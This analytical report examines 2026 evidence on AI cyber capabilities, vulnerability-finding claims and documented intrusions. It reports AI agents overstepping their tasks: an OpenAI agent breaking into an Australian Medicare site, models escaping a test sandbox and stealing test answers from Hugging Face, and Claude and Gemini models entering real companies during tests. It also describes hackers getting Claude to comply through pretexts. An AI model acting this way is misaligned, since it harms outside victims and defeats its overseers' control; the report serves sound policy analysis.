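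Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a similarly mixed conclusion. It considered Mythos Preview a clear advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Twenty-one notable organisations had recorded 262 per cent more high- and critical-severity flaws in May than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of model use to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

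### What maintainers found

Maintainers decide whether to accept a report and fix the code, so their verdicts are some of the best evidence available. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program for transferring data that is built into phones, cars and servers. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that curl's security team confirmed one, of low severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug.

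Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. But other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so only the flaws they had missed were left for Mythos to find. Stenberg also considered AI tools in general significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser.

In November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

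The scanner therefore found a real problem in the code in 41 of 45 cases (91 per cent), but only five of the 45 (11 per cent) were vulnerabilities. Someone could honestly quote either figure as the scanner's accuracy. Curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap. But Stenberg still found the reports "way too eager" to use the word, which fits Garrity's finding that Claude's severity grades are too high.

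Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 security bugs that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort, and Mozilla is unlikely to have put that much work into bugs that weren't real. It also made 12 of its bug reports public earlier than usual so that others could judge their quality.

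Mozilla gives a bug a high grade when it causes certain kinds of memory error, and assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit it. It generally does not build an exploit to find out. Firefox has several layers of defence, so a real attacker would usually have to combine a high-grade bug with others to take over a computer.

Differences between curl and Firefox could explain much of the gap between their results. Firefox is a far larger program. Mozilla built its own harness and ran it on many machines at once, whereas the curl project received a report from one scan. Mozilla had also found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws with the older Opus 4.6 before it switched to Mythos, and it credits its improved methods as well as the better models. Both accounts show that AI finds real flaws in well-tested software, but neither shows how much Mythos added.

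The Firefox figures also show why counting CVEs is a risky way to judge the claim. Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find, with or without AI, under shared CVEs. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs, including those found with Mythos, so a catalogue search like VulnCheck's would have found only three records for them.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Critical rating comes from its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is rated Critical if it can either build, without human help, exploits for zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

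Both conditions leave room for judgement. When OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold, it gave no number for "many" and no test for "hardened". OpenAI's main evidence came from one browser and one operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

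These results would be impressive for a skilled human team, but success against two targets does not show that Astra could do the same to many systems. The condition about zero-days also rules out human help, and OpenAI calls the work "expert-led" without saying how much the experts steered the model. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Astra failed against its fully hardened targets. That failure does not refute OpenAI, but it leaves the zero-day condition without clear outside support.

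AISI considered its Zero Energy results consistent with the Critical rating. The results mainly concern the condition about carrying out attacks when given a broad goal, and are little evidence of how many real systems the models could break into. AISI published them almost three months after OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, so the public could not use them to judge the rating before then.

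The rating required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the company released Astra once it judged them sufficient. Outsiders may find that judgement harder to check than the rating. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 per cent got past the model's own refusals, though filters and monitoring might have caught them. OpenAI chose the requests, so the percentage could be quite different for a determined attacker who invents new ones.

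In a risk report under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". That judgement takes into account Anthropic's monitoring and its assessment of how the model behaves, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns only what a model can do. Readers therefore can't use the terms "very low" and "Critical" to rank the two companies' models.

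The two judgements also need different checks. With enough access, an outside tester can find out whether a model can break into a hardened system. To check an overall judgement of risk, the tester would also have to examine the company's internal monitoring and security. Anthropic left parts of its report out of the public version. It did admit errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

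### What each side stands to gain

Almost everyone who has published detailed evidence has an interest in what it shows. As Newport argued, a developer that calls its model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. But the label can also lead a developer to restrict or delay a model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. A developer that wanted to avoid this would be tempted to understate the danger, so outsiders should look for ratings that are too low as well as too high.

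The critics have products to sell. Fort's conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model suits AISLE, which sells such a system. Vidoc recommends itself at the end of its article, and Semgrep advised organisations without access to Mythos to use its own Multimodal product. Fort declared his interest when he reported that AISLE had found six vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos missed. AISLE also cites a ranking by University of California, Berkeley researchers that places it first in three of eight categories. Anyone can check these claims against public CVE credits, but AISLE acknowledges that such comparisons leave out unpublished flaws.

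Independent testers also depend on developers for access. AISI and Irregular need models before release or with safeguards off, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym tested Mythos Preview in collaboration with Anthropic. A tester who embarrasses a developer might be refused access to the next model. There is no sign that this influenced any of the results described here, but testers would be freer to criticise if they had a guaranteed right of access.

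Maintainers' pride is at stake when others report flaws in their software. Stenberg has written that he cannot help taking criticism of curl personally, which could give him a reason to play down its flaws. His decision to put all 45 of the November reports on a public website is a good answer to suspicions of bias, because anyone can read them and dispute the verdicts.

### Checks that do not expose unpatched flaws

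A developer can prove that it had a document on a certain date without revealing the contents. It runs the document through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document, or write a different document that produces the same string. Once the flaw described in the document is fixed, the developer publishes the document, and anyone can run the function again to check whether the strings match. Anthropic published 15 of these strings in April, and its ledger had 7,349 entries by November.

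A commitment doesn't prove that the hidden file describes a real flaw, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files could even be empty. Once a file is published, readers still have to judge whether the flaw is real and serious. A developer could commit to thousands of doubtful findings and later reveal only the good ones. Anthropic guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger and marking them. The ledger's dates are less reliable, because they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the string first appeared in public. Outsiders who want firm dates need to save their own copies of the ledger.

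Maintainers can confirm that a flaw is real, and they can investigate it privately before a fix is ready. The main limit is their time. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote in the spring that curl was receiving more than one security report a day and that he spent almost all his days working through them. Maintainers also apply different standards, so a count of confirmed flaws is much more useful if it includes each flaw's severity grade.

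Dated disclosure records let outsiders follow each finding from report to fix without knowing what it is. Garrity used Anthropic's ledger to calculate the withdrawals and to show that maintainers had fixed 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws when the ledger showed only 202, and Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice. Such records are useful only if the developer keeps them current and explains any gaps like this.

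Outsiders can start rerunning an AI developer's test once a fix for the flaw is public. They would give several models the old version of the program and the same budget, without telling them where the flaw is. They would also test repaired versions and count every flaw the models report, including false alarms. They would use models trained before the details came out, so that the models could not have learned about the flaw in training. If a model is restricted, its developer still has to grant access.

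None of this covers the tens of thousands of findings that nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed. For those, the company could let an independent body draw a random sample and have experts examine it confidentially. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of real flaws to within about five percentage points. The experts would need to publish only the totals.

OpenAI could use similar methods to support its rating of Astra. It could commit now to the browser and operating-system exploits and to complete records of how the model built them, then publish everything after the software makers have fixed the flaws. The makers could then confirm that the exploits worked with the normal defences on, and the records would show how much the experts had helped.

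## How much AI did in documented intrusions

"Hackers used AI" can mean that someone asked a chatbot to translate an email, or that a program broke into a company by itself. Public accounts of real intrusions often leave unclear how much the AI did. In several of the best-documented cases, nobody meant to attack the victim.

### A scale of AI involvement

At the lowest level of involvement, the model only gives advice. A thief attacking the imaginary bank might ask it to polish a phishing email or explain what a certain server does, but would carry out the attack by hand. In directed work, the model writes or runs the attacking programs, while a person chooses each step after checking the result of the last. At the highest level, the thief gives the model only a goal, such as getting the customer records, and the model plans the steps, attempts them, and changes its approach when something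 fails.

A case can rank high on this scale even if the work was easy, since a model given only a goal may succeed by guessing a password. The scale also does not measure whether AI made any difference. Judging that means estimating what would have happened without it, which depends mostly on how skilled the attackers were and how weak the target was.

Until 2025, most documented misuse was near the bottom of the scale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) lists better phishing messages, faster malware development, translation and research on targets.

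### Attacks that people planned

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built a harness around the agent and told it that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then explored networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected login details, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. People stepped in at only a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

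In this case the AI came close to working from a goal alone, but people still chose the targets, built the harness and made some of the decisions. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If that means working time, each target needed 10 to 20 per cent of the usual human labour, so the same operators could have handled five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller. The model overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work, and Anthropic's estimate may not count all of that checking.

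Critics doubted the account partly because Anthropic published little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses) that other organisations use to look for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders had no good way to confirm the attack or recalculate the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Anthropic had reason to protect its customers and the victims, but it could have shared some traces safely, as security companies routinely do.

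Other analysts accepted the account but questioned how much was new. Woodward and Rogoyski report the view that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the new part was coordinating them and using them at such volume. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI, though it would have needed more staff or more time. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI increases how much skilled attackers can do than that it gives them new abilities.

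The theft of Mexican government data is a more likely example of AI helping someone do what they could not have done alone. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported findings by Gambit Security, an Israeli company that had discovered a hacker's conversations with Claude. For about a month from December 2025, the unidentified hacker asked Claude to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data. Claude objected at first, but complied after the hacker supplied a detailed plan. Gambit said the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved. Some of the public bodies that Gambit named denied being hacked.

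The hacker seems to have directed the work, since they supplied the plan and kept giving instructions. Conversations record both requests and answers, so they are unusually good evidence of what a model did, but weaker evidence of what the hacker could have done without it. Someone who asks a chatbot to write an exploit may be unable to write one, or may want to save time. The detailed plan suggests that this hacker already knew something about hacking.

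Much less is known about the attack on the European Commission, which runs the European Union's administration. The Commission detected the first signs on 22 October 2026 and confirmed the attack four weeks later, after Politico had reported it. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), a spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but would not identify the tool or a motive. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is weak evidence of how capable the attackers were. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand.

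The tool was reportedly Artex, a public harness released in July that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that an unnamed EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cyber security service for EU institutions, had identified it. Even if the official is right, we don't know how much the AI did. The attacker could have given the harness only a goal and let it run, or used it to scan for weaknesses and done the rest by hand. The Commission has published nothing showing which happened, so the case ranks somewhere above advice, but exactly where is unknown.

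The Commission could well have suffered a breach without Artex. Before the tool came out, it had already disclosed two other breaches in 2026, one in January involving software from Ivanti and one in March involving its cloud systems. Officials have not linked the three incidents. Artex may have reduced the effort required. The FBI said in a warning about the tool that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

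### The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had been asked to research medical spending, not to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, and then went to the Medicare website.

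OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, or had kept a way to get back in.

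On the scale, this is work from a goal alone, and the goal did not include an intrusion. People had set the research task, removed the safeguards and left the agent connected to the internet, but they did not choose the target or the method. Without the agent, there would have been no break-in that night, though the flaw would still have been there for someone else to find. Services Australia's staff confirmed that the flaw was real, which makes this one of the few incidents where the victim has independently checked a developer's account of the method.

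OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team did not see the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email. The public found out on 23 September, 96 days after the break-in.

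OpenAI has apologised, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the sites included those of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. OpenAI said it had waited to tell the government so that it could investigate and give a full account. It has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and believes its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff.

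### When models under test reached outside systems

Most of the other accidents happened during hacking tests, so the models had been told to break into something, but not the systems they reached. The table compares the cases with the most detail.

| Developer | What the models reached | How they got in | Did the victims notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Stolen login details and zero-days | Yes, Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity |
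| Anthropic | Systems of three unnamed organisations | Basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords | Two had not, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third in July |
| Google | Protected systems of three unnamed companies | A guessed password in one run, exposed login details in two | Google has not said |

The same firm, Irregular, ran the tests in the Google and Anthropic cases. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular designed the Google exercise around a fictional company whose name turned out to match a real internet domain. Some test environments also had internet access by mistake, so Gemini treated real websites as part of the exercise. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the incidents caused no damage.

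After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched old records and found three incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that in each one a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and then got into a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was trying to solve a capture-the-flag task, and the earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic called the techniques "basic", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

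Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found roughly one affected organisation for every 47,000. This ratio does not show how often models succeed against real companies, because most of the runs presumably never reached the internet and so gave the model no chance to break into a real system. A useful success rate would count only the runs in which a model tried to enter one.

Guessing a password or reusing an exposed one takes little skill, and simple programs have done both for decades. The search for exposed passwords is more interesting. In two of Google's cases, the model searched public code repositories, found login details that someone had left there, and used them on another company's system. A person could have done the same without special ability, but would have had to spend time looking. These cases are therefore better evidence of how poorly some organisations protect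 themselves, and how easily a model can search for their mistakes, than of the limits of what a model can do.

### What Hugging Face adds

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 required far more skill. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, after making both less likely to refuse hacking requests (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an intermediary program inside OpenAI's network.

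The models found a zero-day in that program and used it to get out of the test environment. They then gained wider permissions and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its servers using stolen login details and zero-days, and took the answers from its production database. Along the way, they used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. They relayed their traffic through one of these accounts and stored data in another.

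This is the strongest public evidence that models can carry out a long intrusion against real organisations from a goal alone. The target was a working company with a security team, and nobody had planted a route in, so the incident had most of what sceptics found missing from simulations. Hugging Face detected the activity separately and made it public first, and Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. This partly corroborates OpenAI's account, although most of the detail about the models' actions still comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to assess how the models had behaved.

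GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the Zero Energy network, but it had taken part in this successful break-in at a real company months earlier. OpenAI did not say which model did what, so the prototype may have done the difficult parts. Real companies may also have weaknesses that a carefully built range lacks, such as the exposed login details the models used. Either way, failure on a hardened range does not prove that a model is harmless outside it.

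Hugging Face's security team noticed, contained and investigated the intrusion, which fits the evidence that models' attacks are often easy to detect. But by then the models had already obtained what they were looking for. Being caught an hour later may not matter to an attacker who only wants to copy a file.

News coverage often said that the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski consider this unhelpful because it shifts attention from people's mistakes, especially the decision to disable safeguards in an environment that was not properly isolated. They say the models were following orders to look for complicated ways into a system, and OpenAI had not reliably enforced any limits. They are right about who was responsible, but they understate how far the models went beyond their task. OpenAI had asked the models to build exploits for the flaws in the test, and nobody had asked them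 to steal the answers from another company. Whether this counts as going rogue matters less for judging how much a model can do unaided, because the models chose the target and found the route themselves either way.

### How many accidents there have been

More cases emerged in the autumn as developers searched their records. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. By 26 September, OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them critical. The company had taken months to discover or disclose those two, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

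The number of notifications can differ from the number of successful break-ins. OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to get into the US Department of Education's website, and copied public data from the US financial regulator without authorisation from their trainers. OpenAI decided that the access to the first Australian health agency did not meet its threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". Google did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment. Two companies could therefore have had identical accidents and reported different totals.

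In all these accidents, the users meant no harm, and safeguards were often reduced for testing. The accidents show that a model can do these things, but they are weak evidence of how often criminals use models to do them.

### Whether attacks have increased

If models had made hacking much easier, we might expect a large rise in attacks. In September 2026, Martin reported record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

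Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because a marked rise in attacks can still be much smaller than the rise in fixes. Organisations also take time to notice, investigate and report an intrusion, so attacks from September may not have been visible until November.

Some of the increase may also have come from existing attackers switching to AI. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month, 100 of them with AI, and then start using AI in 300 of the others. AI-assisted attacks quadruple to 400, but the total stays at 1,000. The NCSC published no figures that would separate additional attacks from those that would have happened without AI. It did say that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, and that the agents were faster and more thorough than attackers without them, so it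 would be surprising if the total had not risen at all.

The NCSC found no new weaknesses exploited in these attacks, and Martin adds that, in the NCSC's view, the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Many of the harnesses, including Artex, do the work of professional security testers, which the NCSC said such frameworks were originally designed to do. According to the NCSC's annual review, even state-linked attackers often relied on vulnerabilities that already had a fix. The zero-days used against Hugging Face were therefore unusual in 2026, at least among known intrusions.

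The large number of fixes is poor evidence about attacks. A flaw that a defender finds and fixes first may never hurt anyone, so the number of fixes can rise while attacks fall. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them what was wrong.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's November 2026 article *Double Trouble*. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

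The October figure is about 52 reports a day (830 over 16 days), roughly eight times the spring rate of about 6.7 a day (200 over a 30-day month). At the spring rate, the regulator would have received at most 107 reports in those 16 days. The other 720 or so are far too many to be an ordinary fluctuation.

AI need not have caused the rise in reports. A breach is reported only if someone notices it and decides to tell the regulator. If the organisations attacked had become 50 per cent more likely to notice a breach, and 50 per cent more likely to report one they had noticed, reports would have risen 2.25-fold even with no change in the number of breaches. An eightfold rise in reports would then mean that breaches had risen about three and a half times. These percentages are invented, but publicity about AI attacks could plausibly have had both effects.

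Breaches also come in clusters. If attackers get into one company that stores data for hundreds of others, each of its customers may have to file a report. If one such incident produced 500 of the 830 reports, the remaining 330 would amount to about 21 a day, roughly three times the spring rate. A newly discovered flaw in a popular product could also lead to many reports at once, whether or not the attackers used AI. Sixteen days is also a short period, and people are more likely to publicise an exceptional fortnight than an ordinary one.

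Even a reliable count of AI-assisted breaches would not show how many happened because of AI. If attackers used AI in 60 per cent of breaches but would have carried out half of those anyway, AI would have caused 30 per cent of all breaches. The regulator would need to know what the same attackers would have done without AI, which is close to impossible to establish case by case.

Comparing these figures with reports of other kinds of breach would help separate a change in attacks from a change in reporting. AI has little effect on how often employees lose laptops or send a file to the wrong person, so if reports of those mistakes also rose in October, part of the increase probably came from a greater willingness to report. If they stayed flat while break-ins through internet-facing systems rose eightfold, that would be much stronger evidence that attackers had changed their behavior. The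 dates of the attacks and the number of separate intrusions behind the reports would also be useful. AI is a plausible cause of much of the increase, but the published totals alone don't show how much it contributed.

### What the records miss

Each source of information about AI attacks covers only part of what happens. A developer can examine what its own customers ask its models to do, which is how Anthropic found the espionage campaign. It cannot see what criminals do with a competitor's model, and nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computers. The NCSC said attackers were using cheap open models or buying access from illicit resellers, who stand between the developer and the real user.

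In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, once in ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, at least against a weakly defended network. If a criminal used a downloaded copy of an open model for an intrusion, the developer would have no conversations to find.

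Developers can miss activity even in their own systems. OpenAI took almost two months to document what the Medicare agent had done, even though the agent was its own and ran inside its research programme. A customer trying to hide would be harder to find.

Victims can see what reached their systems, but usually not what produced it. A server's records may show a thousand login attempts in an hour or an unusual command, but a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent could have sent any of them. Investigators can sometimes recognise a public harness such as Artex from its typical behaviour, but attackers can change that behaviour or write their own harness. What is publicly known about AI attacks is therefore skewed towards popular, easily recognised tools.

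Attacks that nobody notices leave no public record, so we ordinarily can't know how many there are. The accidents during testing give some indication, because the developers had records of break-ins that the victims had missed. At least two of the three victims in Anthropic's tests had not noticed. Three cases are too few for an estimate, and the organisations may have been unusually careless, since the models got in by basic means. But the result is a reason not to assume that noisy attacks always get caught, because detection depends on someone watching.

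Missed attacks make the total look too small, but they can make AI's share look too large or too small. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 intrusions and people working without AI carry out 300, so AI's true share is 25 per cent. If victims notice half of the AI intrusions because they are noisy, but only a quarter of the others, they will report 50 AI intrusions and 75 others, and AI's share will appear to be 40 per cent. If AI agents became stealthier than people, AI's share would look too small, and it could appear to fall even as the agents became more dangerous.

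## What the evidence shows about banks

Attackers using AI appear to have taken customer records from large banks and, according to India's cyber security agency, triggered unauthorised payments. There is much less evidence that a model can get a large sum out of a bank and keep it. Stealing money takes several more steps after the break-in, and published AI tests cover almost none of them.

### From the bank's network to its money

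Most of a bank's money exists as entries in its ledgers, so a thief cannot steal it by copying data, as they could with a customer list. The thief has to make the bank send a valid payment instruction, get another bank to accept it, and withdraw the money or move it on before anyone reverses the payment.

Staff at the imaginary bank read their email on one network, while the ledger and the payment systems run on others, with a few tightly controlled connections between them. An attacker who controls an office laptop has to find and take over a machine that can reach the payment network. This is ordinary lateral movement, and a model that is good at it would have an advantage.

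The attacker then faces dual approval, in which one employee enters a large payment and another releases it. An attacker with administrator powers might be able to take over both employees' accounts, but that fails if the second approval also needs something outside the network, such as a physical security key or a phone call. Dual approval can therefore be much stronger at one bank than at another. The attacker could also try to deceive the second employee, and models write convincing messages.

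Transaction monitoring compares each payment with what is normal for that account, and holds those with an unfamiliar recipient, an odd time or an unusually large sum. A thief can try to make payments look routine, but that requires knowing what the bank treats as routine and usually means stealing less at a time. Monitoring may get harder as AI agents start to use online banking, which Hale (2026) describes in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. These agents may be working for the customer, so a bank that blocks every automated login could lock out its own customers.

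Some payments take a day or more to settle, and staff can cancel a suspicious one before the money finally changes hands. Instant payments settle in seconds, so staff don't have that chance. The bank can still ask the receiving bank to return the money, but this only works if the money is still there.

The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, long before frontier models, shows how much these obstacles matter. Hackers got into the bank's network and sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 instructions to pay out about $951 million. The New York Fed blocked 30 of them, worth about $850 million. Of the $101 million that left the account, $20 million sent to Sri Lanka came back, and $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared. The hackers had done everything needed to succeed on a cyber range, but they got less than 10 per cent of the money they requested.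 They still stole $81 million, so the controls don't guarantee that a theft will fail.

Suppose a model always reaches the payment workstation, but its payment has a 30 per cent chance of being approved, then a 40 per cent chance of passing monitoring, then a 50 per cent chance of being moved to another account before anyone freezes it. The theft would succeed 6 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5). These figures are invented, but they show why a model that gets better only at breaking into computers might not steal any more money.

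The published cyber ranges cover only one of these obstacles, the separation of systems. Neither AISI's Zero Energy nor the open ranges from Fudan University include a payment that a second person must approve, software that can hold it, or a receiving bank that can return it. A perfect score on such a range is therefore more relevant to data theft and extortion than to stealing money.

### Tests that count stolen money

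The closest thing to a test of theft involves cryptocurrency. A smart contract is a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to rules in its code. It runs on a blockchain, which is a public shared ledger. If the rules contain a mistake, someone may be able to make the program pay them.

Researchers from Anthropic's fellows programme and MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers, published a test called SCONE-bench in December 2025. It contains 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. On private copies of the blockchains, ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took simulated funds worth about $550 million. The models may have read about many of those attacks in training. From contracts that attackers exploited only after the models' training data ended, the three best models together took $4.6 million in simulated funds.

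The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, and their exploits were worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so a thief using it would have made $218. That is a poor return, but it would improve quickly if models got cheaper or found slightly more.

OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, followed in February 2026 with EVMbench, which uses about 120 flaws found in 40 professional code reviews. One part of the test requires the model to drain a contract's funds on a private blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on just over 70 per cent of those tasks, compared with about a third for GPT-5, which was six months older. Both tests first appeared before Mythos Preview and the Astra models, so these scores probably understate how much the best models of late 2026 could steal.

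Results from smart contracts transfer poorly to banks. A smart contract's code is often public, and anyone can send it instructions, so an attacker can rehearse on an exact copy until the theft works. The program also both holds the money and pays it out. The transfer is usually final within minutes, with no second employee, fraud department or receiving bank to stop it. A model that empties a smart contract has shown that it can find a mistake in a program's financial logic. At a bank, it would first have to reach the program, usually without seeing its code, and would then face all the controls that the cryptocurrency test lacks.

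The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, drew a similar distinction in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). In its hypothetical scenario, criminals using frontier models do catastrophic damage to several cryptocurrency firms, while most of the banks they attack suffer only minor losses and one fails. The ESRB did not estimate how likely this scenario is, so it is an informed guess about who is more exposed rather than a forecast.

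### Attacks on banks in which AI played a part

Three sets of attacks reported in the autumn of 2026 provide more direct evidence. In South Korea, hackers exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Officials believe the hackers used Artex, a public harness that an EU official also linked to the attack on the European Commission.

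President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI agents had taken part in at least some of the attacks, a more cautious claim than those in the headlines. Investigators had found 33 internet addresses that the attackers used, but addresses alone are not enough to establish whether a model was involved. Smalley calls the attacks the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector, although financial firms were already among the reported targets of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

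These are big banks with large security budgets, so the breaches suggest that organisations that invest in security are also at risk. They are weaker evidence that attackers could steal money, because the reported loss was data, which banks often keep on systems for loan applicants or marketing staff that are separate from the ledger. The people whose data was taken may face more convincing fraud later.

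The case in Latin America involved many more targets. According to a security start-up's investigation, reported in The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, a group called CyberCartel automated attacks on more than 400 financial targets with a network of AI agents running on models from Anthropic, SpaceX, Moonshot AI and others. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* makes the stronger claim that the group stole passwords and other details from over 400 institutions. If 400 is the number of institutions attacked, the group may have got into only a handful of them. Either version is a good example of volume uplift, because few gangs could have attacked 400 institutions by hand.

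India's case is the one that involves payments. In November, CERT-In, the government agency that handles computer security emergencies, warned that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). If attackers can do this, they may not have to defeat the payment controls, because the payments look like normal business.

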